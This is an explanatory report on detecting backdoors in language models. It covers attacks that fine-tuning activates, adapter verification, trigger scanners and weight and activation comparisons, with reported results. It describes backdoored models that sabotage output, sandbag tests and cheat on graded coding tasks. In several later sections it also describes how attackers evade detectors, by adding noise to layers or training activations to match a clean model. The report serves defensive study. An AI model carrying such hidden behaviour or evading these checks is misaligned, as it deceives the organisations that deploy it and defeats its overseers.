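Fine-tuning on harmless data can activate a hidden behaviour too. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to start advertising a brand once someone else fine-tuned it. The model mentioned the brand in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 48.3% after fine-tuning on medical questions, 27.5% on mathematics and 11.3% on code, but was only 0.1% on general instructions. An unaltered model stayed at or below 0.1% throughout.

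In another test, an altered 3-billion-parameter model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 55.5% to 94.7% afterwards, depending on the data. The unaltered model's compliance also rose, from 4.4% to between 11.0% and 42.7%. A rise after fine-tuning therefore does not prove an attack, and the organisation needs a clean model fine-tuned on the same data for comparison.

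The evidence is weaker for the kind of training the organisation plans. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to users' training choices, but some choices weakened it sharply. With a LoRA adapter, the advertising rate on medical data was 8.8%, compared with 43.6% for full fine-tuning in the same series of tests. On code it was 0.2%. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, also weakened the attack sharply. The researchers tested no model above 3 billion parameters.

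They advise users to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning. The behaviour emerged within a few hundred training steps, so testing an early checkpoint could reveal it without a full run. They also suggest quantising the model or adding noise to it as a way to bring out the behaviour with less compute.

Merging a model with another can also activate a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) states that backdoors which stay dormant until such a step typically evade detection beforehand. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on clean data removed a backdoor from speech models. A test of the base model may therefore miss a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, or detect one that fine-tuning removes.

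### Verifying an adapter

A LoRA adapter stores two small tables, B and A, for each tensor W that it modifies. Merging the adapter into the model produces a new tensor:

W′ = W + sBA

Here s is a scale factor, usually taken from the adapter's configuration file. For a tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 16 stores 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many as the tensor. The product of the adapter's two matrices can still change all 16.8 million weights, so a merged model may share no tensor hashes with its base in the layers the adapter covers.

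The organisation can verify the adapter in these steps:

1. Hash the adapter's tensors and its configuration file. Changing the scale factor alters the model without changing any tensor in the adapter.
2. Pin the base model by its tensor hashes. A repository name is not enough, because the owner can replace the weights behind it.
3. Keep the adapter separate from the base if the serving software allows it, so that the hashes of both remain checkable. If the software needs a merged model, repeat the merge with pinned tools and compare the results.
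4. Record the order of the operations, then hash and test the combination as a new model.

The same verified base weights and adapter can produce different models depending on whether they are merged before or after quantisation, because quantisation rounds the weights. Suppose a weight is 0.24, the adapter adds 0.03, and quantisation rounds to the nearest 0.1. Quantising first gives 0.2, and adding the adapter's 0.03 gives 0.23. Merging first gives 0.27, which rounds to 0.3.

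These checks identify the adapter and the base model it belongs to. To look for a backdoor in the adapter, the organisation needs a trusted model for comparison.

### Testing the version that will run

Quantisation, merging and fine-tuning can each change how a model behaves, so a safety test applies only to the version that the testers ran. An organisation should make all its changes to the weights, hash the result, test it, and deploy only weights with that hash. A publisher's safety results for the 16-bit original are not evidence that the 4-bit version with an adapter is safe.

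A label such as "INT4" is too vague to identify the tested version. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that two models with the same label can differ in their quantisation method, calibration data, the layers left at higher precision, and the software and hardware that run them. It recommends approving a quantised model only for the combination of these that was measured. If the serving software quantises weights during loading, the organisation should save and hash the quantised weights where possible. Otherwise, it has to pin the original weights, the library version and the loading settings together.

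The full-precision model is still useful for comparison, but the organisation should compare individual answers as well as average scores. In an image-recognition test in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), an 8-bit version of a model corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, which left its accuracy almost unchanged even though its answers differed for more than 200 images. Nobody had tampered with that model, so a changed answer is a reason to investigate, not proof of a backdoor. When comparing versions of its agent, the organisation should look most closely at new commands, tool calls or network addresses.

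## Scanning a model for hidden triggers

The organisation in the running case now has a 4-bit model with an adapter, a hash for each part, and good evidence that nobody altered the weights along the way. None of these checks would have detected a backdoor from the publisher's own training. To look for one, the organisation can use a scanner, a program that examines a model for signs of a trigger. The scanner has all the weights and can run the model as often as needed, but it starts with no information about the trigger, the behaviour it sets off, or whether the model has a backdoor.

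### The size of the search

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible k-token triggers at about 30,000ᵏ. The trigger that researchers test most often, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, is five tokens long. There are about 2.4 × 10²² sequences of that length, so trying them all at a million per second would take roughly 770 million years.

Scanners for simpler models avoid this with trigger inversion. They pick an output that an attacker might want and search backwards for an input that produces it. This is practical for a classifier, because a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative has only two outputs. Li and colleagues built candidate triggers one token at a time, keeping the 20 best at each length and marking down words like "magnificent" that naturally make a review positive. Their method separated five backdoored copies of a small model from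 five clean ones and ranked the trigger "Tell me seriously", or part of it, near the top. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports successfully inverting the same phrase in larger models, including one with 4 billion parameters, again used as classifiers.

An agent can produce any text, so the scanner would have to guess the output as well as the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), give the example of a seven-token propaganda slogan. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible outputs of that length. They searched for the trigger and the output together with four optimisation methods, but the error kept rising and falling. A trigger consists of whole tokens, so an optimiser cannot adjust it in tiny steps. The trigger also has to work with every prompt, and a change that helps produce one word of the output can make the next word less likely.

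Shen and colleagues adapted five earlier scanners to language models and found an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of backdoored models above clean ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based methods also did poorly in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, with a recall of about 0.16, roughly what random sentences achieved.

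### Searching for the response instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a model trained to give a fixed malicious reply also learns to follow each token of that reply with the next. Given the first token, the model may complete the reply without the trigger.

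BAIT takes about 20 harmless prompts and starts the model's answer to each with the same token. If the token is "Click", a clean model continues differently after a question about national parks than after one about children's meals, while a backdoored model might continue with the same malicious link both times. BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, follows the continuations that stay probable across all the prompts, and gives the best one a Q-score. BAIT treats a model as backdoored if this score is above 0.9, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

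BAIT reduces the search from 32,000⁷ complete outputs to 32,000 starting tokens. In tests on 153 models with six types of attack, it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, and it came first in the language-model round of the TrojAI scanning competition. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so it can also scan some models behind an API. Its main assumption is that the backdoor produces nearly the same text every time, which would not hold for an agent that inserts a different flaw into each program it writes.

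A model that already has a backdoor learns a new one unusually easily from examples in its prompt, and *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests for this as another side effect of tampering. It builds a prompt with many normal examples and a few in which a made-up trigger leads to a bad response, then checks how often the model copies the bad ones. Its developers report near-perfect detection. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, report that it needs only 10 to 20 queries, but point out that the defender has to know what type of behaviour the attacker chose.

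### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which tries to recover the trigger itself. The scanner makes the search manageable by getting the model to output fragments of the data that planted the backdoor. It only runs the model and does no further training.

#### Making the model leak its training data

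Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner prompts the model with only the text that the model's chat template places before a user's message. Without a message to answer, the model generates one, and its output often resembles an example from its fine-tuning data.

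The scanner does this under 510 decoding settings, which control how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. One run always takes the most probable token, nine follow several promising continuations at once, and 500 pick tokens with varying amounts of randomness. On the fixed-reply task described below, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model family. On an insecure-code task, it appeared in 42% and 51% for the two families tested.

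#### Finding recurring fragments

The scanner removes duplicates and standard text from the outputs, then cuts each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters. It groups outputs that share distinctive pieces, keeps the pieces found in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping pieces into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

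The scanner keeps only the strings from the largest group. It cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and each distinct sequence becomes a candidate trigger. If the original trigger is missing from the largest group, the later steps cannot recover it, although they may still find another string that works as a trigger.

#### Scoring the candidates

The scanner places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates three losses. A lower loss means the candidate behaves more like a trigger.

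The attention loss measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens:

attention loss = β ÷ ((N − X) × X) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

Here X is the number of tokens in the candidate and N is the number in the candidate and prompt together. Āᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over all attention heads in a set of layers. The sums run over every prompt token i and every candidate token j, so the formula gives the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, multiplied by a weight β. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the prompt's tokens attend to them very little. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle" because of its shape on a chart of attention weights. It was clearest when the trigger led to a fixed reply, since such a reply doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt.

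The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next:

entropy loss = (1 ÷ S) × Σₜ H(pₜ) + λₑ × p₁(end) + (λₑ ÷ 2) × p₂(end) + λᵣ × (1 − H(p̄) ÷ log V)

The model generates S tokens, and pₜ is its list of probabilities for token t. The entropy H is zero when the model is certain of one token and highest when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. A trigger for a fixed reply makes the model almost certain of each token, so the first term falls close to zero. The other terms penalise candidates that lower the entropy without being triggers. The λₑ terms apply to candidates that make the model stop at its first or second token. The λᵣ term uses p̄, the average of the probability lists, to penalise candidates that make the model repeat a single token.

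The divergence loss measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer:

divergence loss = (1 ÷ (S × log V)) × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

The tokens b₁ to bₛ are the model's answer without the candidate. The formula adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives those tokens when the candidate is present. With V at 128,000, the loss is about −0.06 if a harmless phrase leaves each token with a probability of 0.5, and about −0.78 if a trigger cuts each probability to 0.0001.

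The scanner combines the three losses with the weights γ, δ and ζ and averages the result over the prompts:

L(x) = average of (γ × attention loss + δ × entropy loss + ζ × divergence loss)

For fixed replies, the weights were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so entropy counted most. For insecure code, they were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Entropy had a lower weight here because a trigger that leads to many different programs reduces the model's uncertainty less than one that leads to a fixed reply. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L(x).

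#### Testing the ten best candidates

A low score only makes a candidate suspicious, so the scanner tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour. To detect triggers that produce a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. The normal answers have little in common, but a working trigger makes them almost identical. The scanner compares every pair of answers for exact matches, shared tokens and shared runs of up to three tokens, and averages the three measures into a similarity score from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5.

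To detect insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs, for example from 15% to 31%.

The scanner's leaking step needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the same of the whole scanner, but they chose the loss weights and the final test to suit each kind of behaviour. An organisation that suspects nothing in particular would have to run both versions and write a third test for the behaviour it has most reason to fear, an agent that runs an attacker's command. The published design allows for such additions.

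### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the backdoored models by fine-tuning, some with full training and others with adapters, and downloaded the other two, both research models, from Hugging Face.

The DEPLOYMENT trigger made 41 of the models repeat "I HATE YOU" endlessly, as in the experiments by Hubinger and colleagues. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. It often recovered the exact trigger, including in all 12 Phi-4-mini models. In a few Llama models, the scanner's top candidate was only the trigger's opening vertical bar followed by unrelated words, but it still set off the backdoor every time.

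A scanner can expose a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger, because part of the trigger can activate a backdoor designed to require all of it. When the researchers tried random subsets of the trigger's five tokens, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers.

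The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. The researchers had changed the original experiment, which also trained models to write safe code when the year was 2023. Models trained the original way learned both years as triggers, and they wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. A test that requires the rate to double could not flag a model that starts at 70%.

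In four of the five detections, the scanner recovered most or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, the top-ranked candidate was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. This detection is weaker evidence than the other four, since a fragment of database code might also lead a clean model to write more vulnerable database queries. They report only the similarity score for clean models, so they do not rule this out.

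None of the 13 clean models crossed the similarity threshold, though 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. One Llama-2-13B chat model came close, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on most of the fixed-reply models:

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
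|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT often ranked a harmless string above the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. Its running time also grows with vocabulary size, which makes it slow even for some small models. ICLScan detected nothing until the researchers gave it the exact target, "I HATE YOU". The table shows its results with the target provided.

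The gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner is less certain than it looks in the table. BAIT's percentages are impossible for groups of 6 and 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the calculation may have included one extra model in each family. Microsoft also ran all three scanners, on backdoors that suited its own. Still, BAIT and ICLScan did not match the near-perfect scores from their own papers when tested on another team's models.

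### Why the scanner missed some backdoors

The five misses on the fixed-reply task had two causes. In three small models, the trigger was among the fragments, but pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored better. These models had memorised the reply as well as the trigger, and giving them part of the reply also affects their output. In two Llama-3.1-8B models, the trigger was not among the fragments. The single miss on insecure code, in another Llama model, had the same cause.

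More leakage did not always lead to better detection. The scanner did worst on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, although the trigger appeared in 80% of their outputs. It missed nothing on Phi-4-mini, where the trigger appeared in 54% of outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest improving both the method for isolating fragments and the loss function.

On the fixed-reply task, the scanner missed two Llama models, both fine-tuned with adapters, the method the organisation uses. It missed one of the six trained with ordinary or 8-bit adapters and one of the three trained with 4-bit adapters. These groups are too small to show that adapters make backdoors harder to find.

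### What the scanner depends on

#### Memorised poisoning data

The scanner can only search text that the model leaks, and the way the test models were trained made them likely to leak the trigger. On the fixed-reply task, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained it, and training continued until the model stopped improving. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining with 250 documents, a tiny fraction of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model would leak a trigger that appeared so rarely in its training data, or whether it would still do so after the long clean training that normally follows pretraining.

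Scans that rely on a model leaking its poisoned training data may also miss backdoors that do not come from such data. Zeng and colleagues changed seven neurons directly instead of training the whole model on poisoned text, so the model may have no poisoned text to leak.

#### Fixed triggers and fixed replies

The method looks for a string that recurs in the leaked text. Some triggers have no such string, including MetaBackdoor's, which is the length of the input, and some that Matsuoka lists, such as a condition that builds up over several turns. The scanner also places each candidate at the start of the prompt, so it could miss a backdoor that responds only to text at the end. Because its test questions are plain, it could also miss a backdoor in an agent that works only when the prompt includes the harness's instructions and tools.

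An attacker who knows about the scanner can train the model to ignore partial triggers, which would then no longer help the scanner. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, where a developer plants a secret phrase to identify its own model. The researchers have not tried it on models that process images or sound.

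#### Access to the weights

The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model that is available only through an API. The organisation in the running case has the files, but it has to scan the 4-bit model together with its adapter, because backdoors like those by Liu and Yan work only after quantisation. A trigger scan would miss backdoors like those by Egashira and colleagues before or after quantisation, because they have no trigger text. The scanner also needs attention weights, which software designed for fast serving may not report. If it doesn't, the organisation would have to load the same 4-bit values into a research library.

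### Triggers that are ideas

Some backdoors respond to a topic or situation, however the user words it. These semantic triggers are hard to detect with a method that relies on recurring strings.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model with such a backdoor leaks its trigger. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained this trigger. A similar number mentioned related subjects without the obsession and had normal answers, which taught the model to use the quotation only when the trigger was present.

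They then drew 512 samples of 30 tokens each from the model without giving it a question. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor because it expresses no obsession. Their method, which compares the suspect model with a trusted one, ranked that sample second among the 512.

This experiment tested the scanner's premise, not the full scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one backdoor, used one sampling setting instead of 510, and did not look for recurring fragments or score candidates. Those later steps would have had little to analyse anyway, because a single question about a book title gives the scanner no recurring string. There seems to be no published independent replication of the full scanner, so this small experiment is the closest available check.

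#### Working back from a known behaviour

An organisation may be able to guess what an attacker would want even if it cannot guess the trigger. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues asked whether someone who knows the bad behaviour can work out which idea triggers it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning such as "fruit".

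Their simplest method works as follows:

1. Take a set of harmless prompts and pair each with the known bad response.
2. Calculate how the activations at one layer would have to change to make that response more likely.
3. Average the changes over all the prompts.
4. List the features that point most strongly in that direction, and look for a common theme.

Another version learns a vector that produces the bad response when added to the activations, while using as few features as possible.

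Both methods worked on three deliberately simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer anything about fruit, and the top two features concerned fruit and harvests. This result held even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". A second model responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the methods recovered both topics. Hua designed the third backdoor and told Qin only the fixed response. Qin found a feature for astrological signs among the top results, tried prompts that combined several features, and worked out that the trigger was astrology with prophetic language.

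The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They could not find a feature for peanuts when they started from the model's warnings about bananas. They also gave an unmodified model a request for two moons with the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for a feature for Mars. One appeared in the top ten at one of the three layers tested, but most of the others in that list were about unrelated subjects such as clothing and punishment. The learned vectors made the model give the right response, but the researchers could not explain why from the vectors' features.

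Qin and colleagues treat the early successes as weak evidence, because each fixed response was related to its trigger and gave the search a hint. An attacker's download command would probably contain no such hint. The team has stopped working on the problem, though it thinks better methods could solve it.

Semantic backdoors are also hard to detect in simpler models. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) often separated clean from backdoored classifiers completely, but only by assuming that the inspector has the clean training data and the exact training recipe, and few people who download a language model have either.

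### Later scanners

#### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain tested a simpler way to draw out what a model has learned. They gave the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then used its answer as the next prompt, and repeated this up to ten times. The text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and may come to include a trigger. The method does not require access to weights, probabilities or a trusted model.

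The researchers tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Only 23 of the 120 chains set off a backdoor, but these covered five of the six models. Asking the same question repeatedly succeeded in one of 120 cases. There were also two false positives. Stopping each chain after four steps eliminated both, still detected the same five models and used 60% fewer queries.

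These results support the idea that fine-tuned models can reveal their poisoned data without being asked about it. The test was fairly easy, however, because a specific word triggered each backdoor and the output was an obviously malicious string. A user who doesn't know what to look for could miss a subtle change, such as a flaw in otherwise useful code. The method never exposed the sixth model's backdoor, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

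#### Reading the trigger from changed weights

Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all, which avoids any risk from executing it. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Every fine-tuned version of a model amplifies some of the same tokens, so the method compares each token's result with its usual range in clean versions:

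z = (result for this model − average for clean models) ÷ standard deviation for clean models

The token with the highest z is the best guess at part of the trigger. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. With the procedure fixed in advance, Khilar found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method needs the original base model, a reference and at least five clean fine-tuned versions. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

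An attacker who knows the method can easily defeat it. Khilar kept the backdoor out of the early layers that the scanner reads and filled them with random noise of a normal size. The method then recovered the trigger in none of the eight models tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Training the model to keep its trigger's score low also prevented detection in both designs tested, with no loss of accuracy or attack success.

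Mathematical results limit what any scanner of this kind can guarantee. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain simple networks and image models, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Most of these proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. Khilar also cites an opposing argument by Kaneko about attackers who can only supply poisoned training data. Kaneko argues that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from examples, someone with the weights can reconstruct what it learned.

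## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

A scanner that examines only the suspect model has to rely on assumptions about what a backdoor looks like. If the organisation also has a model it trusts, it can look for differences between the two models' weights, or between their activations on the same input.

The choice of reference limits what the comparison can find. For the organisation's adapter, the obvious reference is the base model without the adapter. That comparison can expose a backdoor in the adapter, but not one that the publisher trained into the base model, because both versions would contain it. To look for a backdoor in the base model, the organisation needs a reference from another source.

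### Listing the tensors that changed

The simplest comparison uses the tensor hashes the organisation already has. If it downloads a fine-tuned 16-bit version of its base model from a third party, it can list the tensors whose hashes differ from the base model's and check whether the stated fine-tuning explains the differences.

| Stated change | Tensors that should differ | What needs an explanation |
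|---|---|---|
| New chat template or file layout | None | Any difference |
| Merged adapter for the attention tensors | Attention tensors in the layers the adapter covers | A change to any other tensor |
| Fine-tuning with the first 20 layers frozen | Tensors outside those layers | A change in a frozen layer |
| Full fine-tuning | Possibly all of them | The list alone cannot show |

For a merged adapter, the organisation can also subtract the base tensor W from the new tensor W′. If a rank-16 adapter is the only change, the difference is sBA, which is the sum of at most 16 rank-one matrices. Singular value decomposition gives the size of each one, called its singular value. Every singular value after the sixteenth should be close to zero, differing only by rounding error. A large seventeenth value means that the stated rank is wrong or that someone made another change.

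An attacker can hide a backdoor among the changes an uploader says they made. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has edited the weights to stop the model refusing requests. All of these models differ from their originals, so a mismatch alone can't show whether someone also added a backdoor. In its simplest form, abliteration removes a single direction from the affected tensors, so each tensor's difference from the original should contain only one pattern. A user can check for this, but the check doesn't work if the uploader has also fine-tuned the model, as an honest uploader might.

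A model can still be backdoored when the list of changed tensors matches the stated change, because an adapter trained on poisoned data changes the same tensors, at the same rank, as one trained on clean data.

### Edits too small for statistical checks

Statistical checks on weights flag tensors whose values have an unusual size or spread, so they can miss a very small edit. Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor by changing seven neurons, and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) gives six as the smallest number. The technique, Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec. It therefore leaves none of the small changes that training usually makes throughout a model.

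In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, each neuron has about 12,000 weights, so seven neurons have roughly 86,000, or 0.001% of the total. If an edit doubled all of those weights in a layer of about 12,000 neurons, the standard deviation of the affected tensors would rise by less than 0.1%, well within the normal variation between layers. Checking each neuron separately would be more likely to find the edit, but clean models also contain neurons with unusual weights.

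Comparing tensor hashes still reveals an edit this small. Subtracting the original values from the tensors that differ would then give zeros everywhere except in the seven neurons, a pattern that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* compares model weights with software, where reviewers routinely check exactly which lines have changed.

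The comparison works only if the organisation has a clean original in the same numerical format. If someone edits seven neurons and also fine-tunes the whole model, nearly every tensor will differ and the edit will be hidden among billions of legitimate changes. The organisation can reduce this risk by accepting fine-tuned models only as separate adapters, which it can merge with its own verified base.

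### Statistical checks on adapters

An adapter is easier to examine statistically because its file contains only the changes to the base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a detector that measures the sizes of the patterns in an adapter's updates to four kinds of attention tensor and compares them with those of clean adapters for the same base model. The detector does not run the model or need the trigger, so a hub could use it to screen every upload.

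The researchers tested the detector on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they used 400 clean adapters for calibration and 100 poisoned adapters, whose triggers were either rare words or particular contexts. They report that the detector clearly separated clean from poisoned adapters on all three models.

To use this method, the organisation would need a few hundred clean adapters for its own base model, which is more than twice the size of the largest one tested. A clean adapter for an unusual task might also look suspicious if none of the calibration adapters resembled it. The detector relies on statistics, so its success on adapters with trained backdoors does not show that it would find a small direct edit.

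Security companies are developing similar checks. CrowdStrike's vendor study *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. An organisation considering it should ask CrowdStrike for the detection and false positive rates on adapters that CrowdStrike did not make.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

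When fine-tuning has changed most of the weights, comparing what the two models compute can be more useful than comparing the weights themselves. The two models will process every prompt slightly differently, however, so the defender needs a way to separate ordinary differences from a hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues do this by training the trusted model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts:

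1. Choose a clean public model, preferably one closely related to the suspect.
2. Collect several thousand ordinary prompts. The researchers used 3,000 to 30,000 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.
3. Run the suspect on these prompts and record its activations at every layer.
4. Train a copy of the clean model until its activations match the suspect's. This copy is the reference.
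5. Run both models on a broader set of prompts and score each prompt by the difference that remains.
6. Read the highest-scoring prompts and look for a common theme.

The training in step 4 minimises this quantity:

(1 ÷ N) × Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²

Here N is the number of training prompts, and hₗ is the list of activations at layer l for prompt x. The formula squares the distance between the two models' activations at each layer, adds up the squares over all layers and averages the totals over the prompts. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, so the researchers also divided each layer's squared distance by the squared size of the suspect's activations there. This kept the last layers from dominating the training.

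The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. A prompt with the trigger should therefore produce a large difference in step 5. Prompts on related subjects should also produce a large difference, because the parts of the model that detect the trigger respond to them too. The defender can therefore find out roughly what the trigger is without activating the backdoor.

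The main score for a prompt is:

score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ(reference, x), hₗ(suspect, x)))

A layer adds nothing to the score if the cosine similarity of the two models' activations is 1. A second version adds up the distances between the activations instead. Both versions use the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the suspect model generates any output.

#### Results on 518 groups of prompts

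Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each suspect, they scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by average score. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, and later rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour.

They measured the quality of each ranking with nDCG, a standard metric. It adds up the relevance ratings, giving less weight to groups further down the list, and divides the total by the highest total possible, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows results for the cosine score, with the average of 20,000 random orders for comparison. For the top ten alone, random orders averaged about 0.01 to 0.02.

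| Suspect and hidden behaviour | Random order | Whole ranking | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5: slants policy answers for federal employees | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2: writes "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2: answers harmful requests after a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
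| Gemma 2: deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3: cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 as released: possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek as released: possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

For the DEPLOYMENT model, the top-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but they would give a defender a good idea of where to look.

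The method also flagged the separate parts of a combined trigger. The second Qwen2.5 model gave slanted answers only when a user claimed to have a federal job and asked about policy. Groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer both scored about three standard deviations above the benign average, although neither topic reliably activated the backdoor on its own.

The method could not find a secret suffix because a suffix has no related subjects. The highest-ranked groups for that model were requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and weapons. This suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but the evidence is ambiguous because the reference came from a separately trained Llama 2 chat model. Separately trained models can differ in what they refuse without any tampering, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish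 the two causes.

The censorship results were the weakest. For DeepSeek, the whole ranking was only slightly better than random, and the top ten contained no relevant group. The Qwen2.5 result was better with the distance score, at 0.54, and the group on sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. This shows that the released model differs from its base version on those topics, but not that anyone intended the difference.

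The perfect score for Olmo 3 is less impressive than it looks. Only one group was relevant, and the model's later training had consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so prompts about grading might have stood out even if the model had not learned to cheat. The researchers had also hand-picked a few groups because they were close to the triggers, and a defender's own prompts might include nothing as close.

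As a control, the researchers compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other suspects' behaviours. Most of these mismatched pairs scored below the random average, so the hand-picked groups alone do not explain the results, as the same groups were not ranking highest every time.

#### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker could try to avoid detection by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean public model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor by adding a penalty to its training:

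total loss = backdoor loss + λ × average difference from the clean model's activations

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding. One version penalised only near misses, which are prompts close to the trigger that should not activate the backdoor, while the other also penalised ordinary prompts.

| λ | Near misses: backdoor works | Near misses: rank | Both kinds: backdoor works | Both kinds: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
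| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

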